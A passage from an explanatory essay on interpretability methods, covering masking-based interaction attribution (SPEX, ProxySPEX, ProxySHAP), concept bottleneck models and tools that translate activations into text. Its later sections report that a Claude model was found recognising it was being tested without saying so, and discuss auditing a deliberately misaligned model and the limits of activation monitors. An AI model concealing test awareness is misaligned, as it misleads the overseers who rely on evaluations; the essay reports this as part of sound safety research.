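Faithfulness also describes the model's behaviour on heavily masked text. If a fair coin decides whether to mask each of a thousand words, nearly every test mask hides between 450 and 550 of them. The full text, which we want to explain, is far outside that range. Kang and colleagues partly addressed this with a second test that started from the full text and masked the inputs each method ranked most influential. For long inputs, masking SPEX's choices changed the output more than masking those of the methods that score inputs separately.

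In HotpotQA, people had marked the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's ten strongest interactions contained a higher proportion of marked sentences than the ten strongest from two competing methods that examine every subset of up to three sentences. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was between the three marked sentences.

This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence that the explanations are correct. The annotations show which sentences a person needs, but the model may have used others or already known the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, points out that the annotations do not record interactions between sentences. It also notes that researchers have tried SPEX on only a handful of datasets and have not shown that its explanations help anyone improve a model.

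A test on a trick question comes closer to showing a use. In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. Kang and colleagues changed the story so that the trolley is heading away from the people and pulling the lever might cause a muscle strain. They asked GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, and it wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. SPEX found that both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", jointly pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been repeating the answer to the familiar version.

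Llama-3.2-3B also did badly, with an accuracy of 11.8%. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, which says that you haven't stretched yet. That is odd, because the sentence is a reason not to pull the lever, but accuracy did rise to 20.8% when Kang and colleagues deleted it. Deleting a sentence leaves readable text, so this result doesn't depend on how the model handles placeholders.

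### Reducing the number of runs

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed by using another pattern. When a group of words has a large interaction, smaller subsets of those words usually have large effects too. In the invented example, the pair "never fails" has a large coefficient, and each of its words also has a coefficient. To measure this pattern, they removed one word at a time from each of the strongest interactions and checked whether the remaining subset was also among the strongest. On average, it was more than 80% of the time.

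That makes boosted trees a good choice for imitating the model, because trees find an interaction more easily if one of its words already has an effect by itself. ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked inputs and trains boosted trees to predict its output based on which words are kept. It then calculates the trees' coefficients exactly and keeps the largest ones, and about 200 are enough.

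Butler and colleagues report that this takes about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for equally faithful explanations. With a hundred inputs, that would mean roughly 2,000 runs instead of 20,000. Total time falls by less, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP (a model that matches images with captions), because fitting the trees also takes time. For the question-answering tasks, their main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but their appendix lists the same 3-billion-parameter model that Kang and colleagues used. Both sizes are small by the standards of late 2026.

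The evidence for the pattern comes from only 20 examples for each of two tasks, using DistilBERT and CLIP. Neither model writes text, so we can't assume that the pattern is equally strong in models that do. Boosted trees performed poorly in a simulation where the only effects were interactions among five inputs. Random forests did worse than boosted trees on both the reviews and the Ishigami function.

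The trees also introduce error, because ProxySPEX explains the trees rather than the language model they approximate. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which corrects for this error. It estimates the interactions in the differences between the model's outputs and the trees' outputs, then adds them to the interactions from the trees. The paper also presents a much faster way to extract interactions from deep trees.

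The correction is noisy, and the noise grows quickly with the number of inputs. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of inputs and k is the number that interact. For three-word interactions in a thousand-word text, that would require far more than a million runs, so in practice an analyst has to rely on the trees alone.

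Across 54 datasets, including text, images and tables, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX, and it worked with more than 1,000 inputs. But measuring those errors requires knowing the true interactions. For most neural networks, that means trying every mask, which Thies and colleagues did only for up to 25 inputs. They could calculate the true interactions for larger tables because the model being explained was made of trees, but this may favour ProxySHAP, which also uses trees. The low errors therefore don't prove that ProxySHAP is equally accurate for a language model reading a thousand words.

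### Replacing raw inputs with named concepts

Masking does not describe the model's behaviour across many inputs. We can get such a description by replacing the raw inputs with variables that have the same meaning every time. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, do this for images, where a single pixel, like a word, can mean different things in different inputs. Their model is a concept bottleneck, like the one people used to identify sparrows, and scores each image for named concepts such as "markings and lanes for traffic".

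CLIP supplies the scores by measuring how closely an image matches each phrase. The scores form a table of numbers, so Bénard and colleagues can train boosted trees on them and decompose the trees with TreeHFD, the method from the housing example. They keep the concepts whose main effects account for the largest share of the variance, retrain on those, and get a curve for each one. For satellite images of highways, the curve for traffic lanes rises sharply around a certain score and is nearly flat on either side. The analysis again provides both importance and dependence, and they apply to every image.

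Most earlier concept bottlenecks used a weighted sum of the scores instead of curves. The table compares the two approaches with an average of five concepts per class. For the last two columns, Bénard and colleagues added useless concepts, made by adding noise to the scores of real ones, and measured the proportion of useless concepts among those each model selected.

| Dataset | Accuracy, weighted sum | Accuracy, curves | Useless concepts, weighted sum | Useless concepts, curves |
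|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (10 classes) | 83% | 86% | 50% | 0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 41% | 61% | 72% | 4% |
| Birds (200 species) | 44% | 40% | 72% | 24% |

The weighted sum often gives weight to concepts that make no sense. For satellite images, one such model counted "streetlights and road signs" as evidence for a sea or lake. The true relationship between scores and classes is often a curve, and a weighted sum can use irrelevant but correlated concepts to approximate it. In theory, hierarchical orthogonality gives no effect to a concept that adds no information, but the model with curves still selected many useless concepts for birds, where there were only about 30 images per species.

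Much of the model stays opaque because the curves start from the concept scores, and nobody can read how CLIP computes a score for "on-ramps and off-ramps" from pixels. The score may also contain information that its name doesn't mention. For example, if CLIP gave high on-ramp scores to any image that looked like a highway, the curve would be accurate but its label would be misleading. Bénard and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of leakage can still occur in their model.

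A list of concepts may also be too short to describe an existing black box. When Bénard and colleagues used this approach to imitate a network that detects vehicles, aircraft and boats from above, ten concepts per class reproduced 73% to 80% of the variance in its scores and 93% of its classifications. The remaining 20% to 27% of the variance may depend on features missing from the list. They tested the approach only on images, so we don't know how well it would work with concepts in text.

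### Describing the internal computation

Masking and concept-based explanations relate a model's output to its inputs, but "opening the black box" can also mean describing the computation between them. A language model turns its input into activations, which are long lists of numbers that each layer updates. Researchers can examine or change these numbers directly.

Butler and colleagues applied masking to the internal parts of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They switched off random combinations of attention heads, which move information between words, and measured the model's accuracy on history questions. They studied 96 heads at a time. When they used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep, the reduced model answered more new questions correctly than one whose heads they chose by scoring each head separately.

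Accounting for interactions doesn't always help, though. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the five heads most important for mathematics in a model of the same size, and scored each head separately. With 300 runs over all 1,024 heads, it did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500 runs over 96 heads. But those 500 runs were only a tenth of the number Butler and colleagues used.

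Finding important heads doesn't explain what they compute. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent years trying to explain networks completely by dividing them into understandable components. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

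One of the translation tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two copies of the language model, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested but didn't mention it. Other methods supported these findings.

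That support is necessary because the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could contain a false statement and still allow a good reconstruction. But in a practical test, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with these descriptions than with the alternatives. This is closer to a test of auditing than the apartment experiments were, although the auditors were not people.

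Some researchers are more hopeful about a complete account. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that we can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If this is right, researchers could study a network's own parts without first untangling them, but they would still need to work out how billions of those parts combine to produce one answer.

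A researcher can learn from a text description of an activation what information is present, such as a user's likely occupation, but not its importance or how the output depends on it, since the model may not use that information in its answer. To measure importance, the researcher has to remove the information and see how much the output changes; measuring dependence requires strengthening or weakening it in steps and recording the output each time. Both results would apply to an internal quantity, and the researcher would have to mask the text again to trace that quantity back to particular words.

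But an internal quantity can make a short explanation possible where masking can't, just as a count of the −1s did for parity. For example, an activation might encode the conclusion that the model is being tested, based on small clues in hundreds of words, none of which matters much alone or in a small group. SPEX would find no large coefficients to report, but one sentence could describe what the activation encodes.
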